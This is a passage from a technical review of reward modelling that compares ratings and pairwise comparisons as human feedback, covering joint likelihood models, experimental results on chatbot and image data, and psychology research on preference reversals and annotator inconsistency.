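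No single kind of feedback was best on every task. Demonstrations did best on Lunar Lander, with a score of 115.7, while ratings alone reached 100 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. On a grid, ratings reliably identified the goal but provided little information about the squares around it. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led to high rewards for squares that the agent merely passed through often. Using all four kinds of feedback was best or nearly best on four of the six tasks and recovered the true reward most accurately on two of the three grids.

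Training one model jointly worked better than training four separately and averaging their rewards. The joint model scored 100, 100 and 95.3 on the three grids, while the averaged models scored 94.1, 54.9 and 47.3. This is the clearest evidence for a shared likelihood, because both methods combine several kinds of feedback. Separately trained models have unrelated reward scales, so one model can dominate a plain average.

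The comparison with single kinds of feedback is less fair. On the grids, the joint model had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and a demonstration, while a model trained only on ratings had only the 64 ratings. When the total number of judgments was held equal, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, but on the grids one informative kind often beat a mixture. Baur and colleagues also tuned the allocation and other settings using performance on the true reward, which a developer with human feedback could not do. The main conclusions concern all four kinds together, so they are only indirect evidence about combining ratings with comparisons.

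#### When the noise model is wrong

Baur and colleagues also corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without changing the reward model's noise assumptions. For comparisons, they reduced β from 5 to 0.01, which makes the choices almost random. For ratings, they added a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. If this is added to the logistic error, the total noise is about 1.5 times the assumed level, a much milder corruption than the one for comparisons.

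With all four kinds of feedback available, the model kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. When demonstrations were corrupted, it kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on another. The paper contrasts the 90% figure with models that used a single kind of feedback, which fell to as little as 10% of their original performance. But the 10% figure is for corrupted demonstrations, and the joint model also did badly with those.

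Baur and colleagues conclude that joint inference compensates for errors in one source of feedback. But the other sources may have been good enough on their own, since demonstrations alone scored 95.0 on one of these grids. Leaving out the corrupted feedback would have tested this. If the score had stayed the same, the corrupted feedback would have neither helped nor hurt the joint model. The tests also used one true reward for all the feedback, so they don't cover people whose ratings and comparisons reflect different standards.

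### Comparisons from a distribution over ratings

A reward model can also predict ratings first and work out comparisons from them. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a language model reads a response and assigns probabilities to the numerals 1 to 9. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A beats B) = Σ over levels i of P(A gets i) × P(B gets less than i).

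Suppose there are three levels, and A's probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, while B's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, B wins with probability 0.11, and they tie with probability 0.26. If A won the comparison, the training loss is −log 0.63. The model has no cutpoints and no single hidden reward. To train a chatbot, the method uses the average level as the reward, which again assumes that the levels are evenly spaced.

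The loss counts ties as failures, which can push the model toward wide rating distributions. Suppose people split evenly between two responses, and the model puts all its probability on a rating of 5 for both. Each response then has zero probability of winning, so the loss is infinite. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over all nine levels for both, each response wins with probability 4/9, and the loss is 0.81. A wide distribution can therefore reflect the treatment of ties as well as uncertainty about the rating. Counting half of each tie as a win would remove this incentive.

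#### Adding quality labels

With comparisons alone, the levels have only an order, and any other meaning comes from what the language model already associates with the numerals. The paper therefore also labels some responses "bad", "normal" or "good" and assigns these labels to levels 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The developers chose these boundaries, which act as cutpoints.

In the simplest version, if the winner is "good" and the loser is "bad", the loss becomes

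−log P(winner gets 7–9) − log P(loser gets 1–3).

When the two responses have different labels, training is ordinary classification of two ratings, and the comparison adds nothing because the labels already imply it. When both have the same label, the comparison still determines which should score higher within that range. The final version accepts a wider set of score combinations, so training keeps raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's even when both are already in the right range. Removing this change reduced performance by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points on a test of factual and technical correctness.

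An experiment on role-playing shows the effect of mixing data. All the models started from the same seven-billion-parameter language model, and each model's score is the average of four measures of how well it picks good and bad responses.

| Training data | Comparisons only | Comparisons and quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Role-play and general conversations | 68.1% | 70.2% |

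Adding the general conversations raised the labelled model's score by 4.8 points, even though they had no quality labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on both datasets scored 66.3%, or 67.9% with margins. On general benchmarks, replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Quality labels raised that model's score on correctness from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3% to 88.9%. According to the paper, these mixed results may be due to errors in the labels, most of which came from an AI model with only simple manual corrections.

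### Turning ratings into comparisons

The quickest way to combine ratings and comparisons is to convert each pair of ratings into a comparison and train a single Bradley-Terry model. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* similarly converts ratings of images into comparisons. Viewers first rate each image's degradation from 0 to −3, and the image with the better rating in each pair counts as the winner. Viewers then directly compare only the images that the ratings left unresolved, and a Thurstone model combines all the results into one scale. This saves effort, but it treats a pair rated 0 and −3 the same as a pair rated 0 and −1.

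Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, prove that such conversions always lose information when the scale has at least three levels, even if one records every tie. They propose modelling several ratings together, using an adjacent-category model for each item and extra parameters that link the items. For chatbot responses, the items could be attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The links can represent an annotator's tendency to rate wordy responses as unhelpful, whereas a model with independent errors would count the two ratings as separate evidence.

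Comparisons follow from the joint probabilities of the ratings. With a two-level scale and no links, this leads back to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A gets a thumbs up from 80% of people and B from 50%, independently. A does better 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time, B does better 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, and the other half are ties. A's odds of winning are 4 to 1, which is also the ratio of its odds of a thumbs up to B's (4 and 1). In general, if P(up) = σ(r − ψ₁) for each response, then

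P(A beats B, given that they differ) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The cutpoint cancels, leaving exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Logistic rating errors are consistent with Bradley-Terry here because the comparison uses only the reported ratings and leaves out ties.

Keeping the full ratings made little difference to predicted comparisons. Chen and colleagues simulated five-level ratings from their own model and measured the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Their model's error was 0.1449, compared with 0.1451 for a Bradley-Terry model with ties and 0.1441 for the true probabilities. On 234 people's ratings of five films, their model predicted the observed preferences better than a ranking model without ties, particularly for evenly matched films. But they broke ties for the ranking model by a fixed sorting rule, which always favours the same film and distorts its predictions most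 when films are evenly matched. They leave the use of their loss in reward models to future work.

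## When does collecting both kinds of feedback help?

A joint model can use any mixture of ratings and comparisons a developer already has. A developer who hasn't collected data yet must decide how to split a budget between the two, and a mixture isn't always best. The best split depends on what each judgment costs, how noisy it is, how far apart the items are, and how the developer chooses which items to show.

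### How much one judgment reveals

The information in a judgment is one divided by the squared standard error of an estimate that uses only that judgment. In the ordered-logit example, one rating of response A had a squared standard error of 3.2, so its information is 0.31. The next table uses the same cutpoints (−2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5) and sets both noise scales to 1. It shows how much information about the difference between two rewards comes from comparing the responses once or from rating each of them once. The last column gives the price of a comparison, as a multiple of the price of one rating, above which ratings provide more information for the same money.

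| Pair | Rewards | One comparison | One rating of each | Break-even price of a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, mid-scale | 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.5 ratings |
| Far apart | 0 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.7 ratings |
| Close, near the top | 5 and 6 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 19 ratings |

A comparison is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. At a reward difference of 3, the better response wins 95% of the time, so comparing the two adds little information. Ratings are more informative for that pair because the two responses usually fall into different categories. Near the top of the scale, both responses get a 5 more than 90% of the time, so ratings hardly distinguish them. A comparison is as informative there as in the middle of the scale, because it depends only on the difference in reward.

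These break-even points depend heavily on noise. Doubling the noise in ratings raises the first row's break-even point from 2.5 ratings to about 10, while doubling the noise in comparisons instead lowers it to 0.8.

The table covers the case where the developer already knows which pair matters. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 responses, and a developer looking for the best response learns little from comparing the two worst. Rating each response once gives its rough position, and the developer can then compare the ones that look best.

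### Time and noise in human experiments

In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) had people judge images and videos to measure the effort and noise involved in comparisons and ratings. They converted the comparisons into a quality scale with Thurstone's model and plotted it against average ratings. The relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.98 for 60 compressed videos and 0.90 for a set of distorted images. For the lowest-quality images, comparisons implied worse quality than ratings did. A floor on the rating scale would produce that pattern, but there were too few such images to justify fitting a curve.

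The constant c is the error in ratings divided by the error in the impressions behind comparisons. It was 1.5 for the videos and 1.24 for TID2013, a collection of over 3,000 distorted images. It was 0.8 for LIVE, another image collection, so its ratings were more reliable than the impressions behind its comparisons.

Neither ratings nor comparisons are faster to give in general. On TID2013 images, people took 7.7 seconds per rating and 3.4 seconds per comparison, but White and colleagues' participants gave ratings faster than comparisons. Those participants had only two rating buttons, while the image raters had to pick a point on a scale from 0 to 100.

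Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues simulated judgments of 30 images to see whether rating or comparing makes better use of time, using the response times from TID2013 and a c of 1.24. The simulated comparisons followed a tournament that paired images with similar records, so most pairs were close. After about 4,600 seconds of work, the typical error was 0.28 for ratings and 0.20 for comparisons, where a difference of 1 means that 75% of people prefer the better image. They also varied c and had half the observers rate and half compare. This mixture was a compromise between the two modes, useful mainly when nobody knows which one is noisier.

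They recommend estimating c with a small pilot study, then collecting ratings if c is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. This rule doesn't account for how long each kind of feedback takes. With ratings on such a fine scale, rating two equally good images once each is as informative about their difference as comparing them once when c is √(π/2), or about 1.25. In TID2013, c is almost exactly 1.25, so comparisons did better there mainly because they were quicker. Two ratings took 15.4 seconds and a comparison took 3.4. At those speeds, comparing similar images is the better use of time whenever c is above about 0.6.

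#### The case for comparisons alone

In 2016, Shah and colleagues published experiments in which people did seven tasks in both formats, such as guessing ages from photographs and distances between cities. As Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues summarise them, comparisons were more accurate in most of the tasks and took less time. They reanalysed four tasks that have known right answers:

| Task | Error, ratings | Error, comparisons | Error, both | c | Hours, ratings | Hours, comparisons |
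|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Ages | 0.44 | – | 0.39 | 0.76 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Piano notes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.74 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

The reanalysis supports comparisons less clearly than the original summary does. Comparisons had the smaller error only for piano notes, and for spelling mistakes they were less accurate and slower. The two formats ordered the items about equally well for distances and spelling.

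For spelling mistakes, adding the comparisons to the ratings raised the error from 0.79 to 0.89, even though the "both" column uses all the judgments from the two experiments. If the joint model is correct, extra data should lower the error on average, so the increase must be due to either chance or a poor fit between the model and the judgments.

#### Joining separate groups of comparisons

The table gives no error for the age comparisons alone because they formed separate groups of photographs, with no comparisons between groups. The ratings connected the groups, so a mixture has a clear advantage over comparisons alone here. In another simulation, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the comparisons into two unconnected groups and removed a fifth of the ratings. The mixture still had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.20 for fully connected comparisons that took about the same time.

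In *LEHA-CVQAD*, Gushchin, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) used this approach for 6,240 compressed video clips made from 59 source videos. They collected about 1.8 million comparisons, all between versions of the same source. Then 1,496 people rated a small selection of clips, which included the best, middle and worst versions in each group as well as the originals. A joint model, which used Bradley-Terry for the comparisons, put every clip on one scale.

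Chatbot developers could likewise have raters score a few responses to each prompt, as long as the raters apply the same standard to every prompt. Gushchin and colleagues report that the joint scores correlate highly with the scores from comparisons alone, but this doesn't test whether their raters applied the same standard to every source, as comparing clips from different sources would.

### SCoRa and the search for top items

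Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, looked for conditions under which a mixture beats both pure strategies. They note that most earlier studies favoured comparisons. Their model, SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item whose score r₀ the model learns. The probability of a rating t is

P(t) ∝ g(t) e^(t(r − r₀)),

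where g is the distribution of ratings for an item exactly as good as the reference. A comparison follows the same formula, with r(A) − r(B) as the difference and a distribution of its own. If only two answers are possible, this is the Bradley-Terry model up to the unit of reward.

With evenly spaced ratings, the formula is an adjacent-category model in which g fixes everything except the overall level, so fitting it to data can't show that one category is wider than another. In the simulations, g makes all ratings equally likely for an item at the reference level. With five ratings evenly spaced from −1 to 1, an item 1 unit above the reference gets the top rating 43% of the time and the middle one 16% of the time. The top rating is the most likely for any item above the reference, so the simulated ratings distinguish poorly between good items.

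#### A convex loss

Write x for r − r₀, or for r(A) − r(B) in a comparison. The loss for one judgment is

loss = Φ(x) − t x,

where Φ(x) is the logarithm of the average of e^(tx) over the distribution g. Φ is convex and t x is a straight line, so the loss is convex. Fageot and colleagues add a penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees exactly one minimum and keeps the scores finite. As with the ordered logit, these guarantees don't extend to a neural network.

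The gradient in x is again the expected answer minus the actual one, so a new rating raises an item relative to the reference only if it is higher than the expected answer. Fageot and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one added, removed or changed judgment can move the scores. A stronger penalty tightens this limit but makes the scores fit the data less closely.

#### When mixing wins in simulation

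In their first simulation, mixing ratings and comparisons had no advantage. The simulation used 100 items with normally distributed scores and chose what to judge at random. Each rating or comparison counted equally toward the budget. As the budget grew from 10 to 100,000 judgments, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split all approached a perfect correlation with the true scores. Comparisons alone did slightly better than the other two.

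Fageot and colleagues then changed several conditions at once. They made a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating and drew the true scores from a Cauchy distribution, in which a few items lie far above the rest. They collected the ratings first and used them to choose pairs to compare, favouring pairs of items with high estimated scores. They also measured accuracy with a correlation that weights each item by e to the power of its true score.

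Under these conditions, mixtures did best at every budget. The largest gain came when comparisons cost eight times as much as thumbs-up-or-down ratings, items belonged to five known clusters, and the budget could pay for 100,000 ratings. The weighted correlation was about 0.6 for either mode alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. The exact split hardly mattered, as long as each mode received at least 10% of the budget.

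However, the top one or two items determine almost the whole correlation. Among 100 scores from this Cauchy distribution, the highest is typically about 46 and the second highest about 19, and the exponential weights magnify that gap. The largest budget is also equivalent to 1,000 ratings of every item, and Fageot and colleagues concede that collecting several independent ratings of one item from the same person is unrealistic.

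The comparisons-only strategy was also at a disadvantage because it had no ratings to guide its choice of pairs, so it compared random ones. An additional experiment corrected for this by using early comparisons to choose later ones. The ratings had five levels, and each comparison used as much of the budget as three ratings. Starting with ratings and spending about half the budget on comparisons still gave the best result, though mixing helped less than in the most favourable case. This is better evidence for rating first, because both strategies used earlier feedback to choose pairs.

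### Choosing the next question

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use an algorithm that selects, after every answer, whether to collect a rating or a comparison next, and for which items. The task is to pick the best few of 10 to 160 items with a budget equal to four ratings per item. Ratings are thumbs up or down and are correct 75% of the time for a random item. Comparisons of random pairs are correct 85% of the time, and each uses as much of the budget as two or three ratings. The loss is the total quality of the truly best items minus that of the items picked, so a near miss adds little to the loss.

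The algorithm estimates every item's quality and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. It sets a cutoff that the right number of items are expected to exceed, then asks the question that should most reduce the expected loss from putting items on the wrong side, per unit of budget. Near the end, it switches to a rule that considers only the immediate effect on the selection. That rule works badly earlier because often no single yes-or-no answer could change the current selection, which leaves no basis for choosing a question.

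#### Why the average level doesn't help

An early version of the algorithm collected too many ratings. Suppose the qualities of three items are either 3, 2 and 1 or 13, 12 and 11. The first item is best in both cases, so finding out which case is true can't improve the selection. Unlike comparisons, ratings can distinguish the two cases. The early version measured every item against a fixed cutoff, so it counted this reduction in uncertainty as progress and favoured ratings.

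In the corrected version, the cutoff moves with the estimated qualities. The weights on the items add up to 1 and are largest for items near the cutoff, so if all qualities rise by 10, the cutoff also rises by 10 and no item's distance from it changes. Ratings then count as useful only if they help order the items. A developer who also needs to know whether the best item is good enough would have reason to value the average level, but this objective omits it.

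#### Ratings early, comparisons late

In an example with 40 items and two places, each comparison used as much of the budget as three ratings. The algorithm used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, which it spread almost evenly at first and then concentrated on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between items near the cutoff.

The results below come from 1,000 simulated runs in each of 24 settings. Using ratings alone led to losses 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as those of the full algorithm. When a comparison cost as much as two ratings, using comparisons alone did about as well as the full algorithm, so ratings added little. When a comparison cost as much as three ratings, the loss from comparisons alone grew by 57% to 167%. The full algorithm's loss grew less, by 43% to 88%, because it could replace some comparisons with ratings.

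A simple schedule captures much of this benefit. Goldberger and Rudi also tried spending the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons, and let the algorithm pick the items. The full algorithm did better in 22 of the 24 settings, by up to 29%, and the differences in the other two were within the range of chance. The choice of items mattered more than the schedule. A version that looked only for immediate improvements, and used the full algorithm's rule when it found none, had a larger loss than the full algorithm in 23 settings, and in 16 of them the loss was more than 30% larger.

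The algorithm must be given people's accuracy in advance. Without the true values (85% for ratings and 90% for comparisons), its loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160. It became overconfident about the first few good items and started comparing them before it had rated the others enough. Differences in raters' strictness did much less harm. Half the simulated raters had a low cutpoint and half a high one, but each judgment came from a new person chosen at random, so these differences only added noise.

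### Averaging reward models trained separately

Developers can also collect both kinds of feedback, train a reward model on each, and average the outputs. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* with six types of simulated feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and demonstrations. They trained one reward model per type, each on 10,000 examples, and then used the average of the six models' rewards to train simulated robots.

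On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single type of feedback. On Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. The average used six times as much feedback as any one model, so matching the best type is a modest result. Because the averages cover all six types, these results are also weak evidence about combining only ratings and comparisons.

One likely problem is that the two models' rewards are on different scales, which MAVRL's joint training avoids. The rating model learned to make the rewards over a segment of up to 50 steps add up to the segment's rating, so a 50-step segment rated 10 has an average reward of 0.2 per step. The comparison model has no such constraint, so its rewards can grow large enough to dominate the average. Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to uncertain models, but they warn that the uncertainty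 estimates may be poor.

The comparisons were also at an unusual disadvantage because Metz and colleagues left out pairs whose returns differed by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. Comparisons can add most to coarse ratings when pairs are this close.

### Chatbot responses that people both rated and compared

The HelpSteer2 annotators rated both responses to a prompt before comparing them, so the dataset has both kinds of feedback on the same responses. The preferences usually agreed with the ratings, and their strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators' combined preference favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is evidence from human annotators that comparisons can distinguish responses that get the same score on a five-point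 scale.

Collecting both ratings and comparisons makes sense when annotators spend most of their time reading. If an annotator needs 60 seconds to read each response and 5 seconds to give each answer, rating two responses takes 130 seconds, and adding a comparison takes only 5 more. A comparison alone would take 125 seconds, nearly as long as the two ratings. Fageot and colleagues make the same point about long videos and books, where most of the effort goes into studying the item. However, a comparison by the same person partly repeats the information in the ratings.

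Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used these data to train reward models, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B. A regression model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best model trained on comparisons, which used the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, scored 92.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss makes good use of the strength of each preference.

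They first trained the regression model on ratings, then used its weights as the starting point for training on comparisons, rather than combining both kinds of data in a joint loss.

| Loss for comparisons | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Starting from the regression model raised scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points with every loss, but only the scaled version beat the regression model alone, by 0.7 points. That lead is equivalent to about 21 of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks if all tasks count equally. The paper's best score, 94.1%, came from the scaled model with one further adjustment and led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

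Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information in the ratings and comparisons. They also point out that a fresh reward model starts training with a high loss, and that the regression model may simply be a better starting point. One could separate these explanations by starting from a model trained on the same comparisons and checking whether a second round of training helps as much.

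In this sequence, the final rewards may not stay on the rating scale, because the second stage uses only comparisons and can shift the level learned in the first. RewardBench wouldn't detect such a shift. The experiment therefore measures how much ratings help with ordering responses, but doesn't test whether the combined model's rewards still indicate when both responses are bad.

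## Do ratings and comparisons reflect the same preference?

A joint model uses one reward function for ratings and comparisons, so it assumes that both express the same preference. People sometimes rate one response higher but choose the other, but noise alone can produce many such contradictions, so they do not by themselves show that the assumption is false.

### How much conflict noise can produce

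Responses A and B again have rewards of 0.8 and 2.0, the cutpoints are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, and both noise scales are 1. One person rates A, another rates B, and a third compares the two. The table shows how often each combination of results occurs.

| Result of the ratings | Comparison favours B | Comparison favours A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rated higher | 42.9% | 12.9% | 55.8% |
| Same rating | 18.3% | 5.5% | 23.8% |
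| A rated higher | 15.7% | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| Total | 76.9% | 23.1% | 100% |

The ratings and the comparison give opposite winners 29% of the time, even though both are based on the same reward. Counting tied ratings as conflicts raises the figure to 52%.

Ratings conflict with other ratings just as easily. If two more people rated A and B, the result (B ahead, A ahead or a tie) would differ from the first result 59% of the time. A conflict rate between feedback modes therefore means little unless we know how often each mode conflicts with itself. Conflict due to noise also becomes rarer as judgments accumulate. With 21 ratings of each response and 21 comparisons, the average rating would favour B about 98% of the time, and the majority of comparisons would do so more than 99% of the time.

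Noise can produce only a limited amount of conflict, though. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows this for AI judges that compare the same two responses twice, once in each order. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, its verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. In the study, 55.4% of verdicts changed with the order, so noise can't be the whole explanation. One judge, Gemma, had a rate of 78.8%, which is what one would expect if it picked the first response 88% of the time regardless of quality.

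The same reasoning applies to feedback modes. Leave out ties, and suppose that ratings favour the better response with probability p and comparisons favour it with probability q. They pick opposite winners with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

With a shared reward, p and q are both at least one half, so this probability is at most 50%. For A and B, it is 37.5%. A rate above 50% would be evidence against a shared reward, but a lower rate is compatible with either view.

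### Choices and prices for gambles

Psychologists have found contradictions that noise doesn't easily explain. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, studied gambles with similar expected values. One offered a 97% chance of winning $4 and another a 31% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. People tended to choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards, while people who choose have no such starting point.

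The economists Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit this finding, but they replicated it.

Noise alone can produce lopsided contradictions between choices and prices, although the lopsidedness is often used as an argument against noise. According to *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, people choose the safer gamble but price the long shot higher far more often than they do the opposite. Suppose people really prefer the safer gamble, and they choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, because pricing is harder. They then choose the safer gamble and price the long shot higher 36% of the time, and do the opposite 6% of the time. These rates would require prices to be over five times as noisy as choices. The better evidence against a shared value is that most people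 choose one gamble but most price the other higher.

#### Ratings, prices and incentives

In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) had 48 students rate the attractiveness of 36 gambles, state buying and selling prices for them, and say how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other in 225 pairs. The students' preference orders differed between tasks. In a second experiment, 24 people played for money whichever of two gambles they had ranked higher. This gave them good reason to rank the gambles the same way in every task, but their preference orders still differed.

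Mellers and Chang's group could explain the results by assuming that people perceive probabilities and prizes the same way in every task but combine them differently. People appear to add these values when rating and multiply them when pricing. Suppose the safer gamble has a value of 9 for its probability and 2 for its prize, while the long shot has values of 3 and 7. Adding gives 11 and 10, so the safer gamble gets the higher rating. Multiplying gives 18 and 21, so the long shot gets the higher price. The ranking reverses even though nothing in the example is random and neither answer is a mistake about the gambles.

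#### The most important attribute

Pricing a bet is a poor analogy for rating a chatbot's response. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, attribute preference reversals mainly to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large payoff, because giving an answer in dollars draws attention to the dollars they could win. A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't correspond to any feature of a response in this way.

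A second effect, known as the prominence effect, seems more likely to carry over. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they match them by adjusting one until it is as good as the other. For example, a person might choose the safer of two cars but give safety less weight when asked to set a fair price difference between them. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the result to ratings, where the weight on the most important attribute fell between its weights in choice and matching. It also found that in decisions without risk, the prominence effect was much stronger than the effect of answering in particular units.

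If this holds for chatbots, accuracy should influence comparisons more than ratings when people consider it the most important attribute. Graded comparisons wouldn't remove this difference, because people's judgments of how strongly they preferred an option followed the same pattern as their choices. These experiments used options with two clearly stated attributes, such as price and quality. The attributes of a chatbot's response are harder to separate, so the effect could be weaker or stronger.

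### Stable values or constructed preferences?

Many psychologists concluded from such results that people often don have a complete set of preferences before they are asked. *Compatibility Effects* describes preferences as constructed in the process of asking for them. The best argument for this view is that ways of asking that ought to be equivalent produce predictably different orders, even when people would gain from being consistent. A comparison draws attention to the differences between two responses, while a rating requires the person to think of a standard. If people form a judgment only when asked, then ratings and comparisons create two different judgments, and there is no earlier one for a reward model to recover.

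The opposing view is that people's values are stable and the inconsistencies come from how they express them. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values*, which develops a theory that Goldstein and Einhorn proposed in 1987, shows mathematically how someone with consistent preferences can choose A over B but rate B as more attractive. Outside gambling, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between ratings and comparisons of compressed videos, which is hard to explain if people construct a separate preference for each task. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that an AI judge's inconsistencies and its disagreements with people both depend on how close the two responses are. If values are stable but noisy, contradictions should be common for close pairs and rare for clear ones.

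Each view probably holds for different material. People can see how badly compression has damaged a video, but they have to decide whether an answer about a politician is balanced or evasive.

However, stable values would not be enough to justify the joint model. A threshold model applies the same cutpoints to every response, whereas expression theory lets the mapping from value to answer differ between gambles as well as between response modes. Under expression theory, preferences can therefore be stable, but the assumption that makes ratings and comparisons easy to combine no longer holds. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that their results on ratings and buying prices were inconsistent with both expression theory and contingent weighting, the theory that people weight attributes differently in each task.

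### Conflicting feedback on chatbot responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise comparisons of the same responses, which were written by Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model. Thirteen people gave the ratings and another thirteen made the comparisons, with each label combining the judgments of three people. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rated and compared the responses. Bansal and colleagues converted each pair of ratings into a winner or a tie, and reported that the ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs, with most disagreements involving ties.

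| Ratings and comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one mode only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The agreement is low. If ratings and comparisons had been unrelated but produced winners and ties at the same rates, they would still have matched 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

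But people who worked in the same mode also disagreed with one another. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, the ratings in the table agree with the comparisons 63% of the time. If noise were the only cause of conflict, the second figure should be somewhat higher than the first, because the ratings and the comparisons each combine three people's judgments. The two modes may differ modestly, but most of the 60% conflict looks like ordinary disagreement about similar responses. The pairs with conflicting results were also closer in quality, as we would expect if noise caused the conflict.

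GPT-3.5's comparisons were unreliable in a different way. Its instructions didn't include the option of a tie, so Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses, which happened for 47% of pairs. Its comparisons contradicted one another about as often as random choices would, so they could hardly have agreed with its ratings.

Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate two responses shown together. In 58% of cases, the winner differed from the winner under separate ratings. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses at once. But noise could also explain the difference, since the worked example above shows that repeating noisy ratings can produce a conflict rate of 59% without any change in how people judge. A second round of separate ratings would have helped test this.

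Annotators' explanations for their judgments offer some support for a real difference, but they are not all consistent. According to the paper's abstract, people rated dense responses higher but preferred accurate ones when comparing. In an example in the main text, however, the people comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while the raters marked it down for its density.

#### Does each mode favour its own reward model?

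Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. When people compared the picks with an older OpenAI model's responses, the ratings-based picks won 39.2% of the time and the comparison-based picks won 45.1%, up from 33.9% without selection. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5 points for the ratings-based picks and 4.3 for the comparison-based picks. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each type of evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same type of feedback.

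If ratings and comparisons reflect the same reward, we would expect a smaller lead under ratings, because ratings produce more ties. In the worked example, counting ties as half a win, B's advantage over an even score is about a third smaller with ratings than with a comparison. The comparison-based picks' lead of 5.9 points should therefore have shrunk to about 4 points under ratings. Instead, they trailed by 0.7 points, or about four instructions out of 553. This may reflect a difference between the modes, but with so few instructions it could plausibly be chance.

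### Do annotators have preferences to report?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether an annotator's answer reflects any preference at all. They looked for pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly the same thing, on scales from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the same was true of 36% of 673 pairs.

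Some of the differences are very large. One person scored the same reply to a greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

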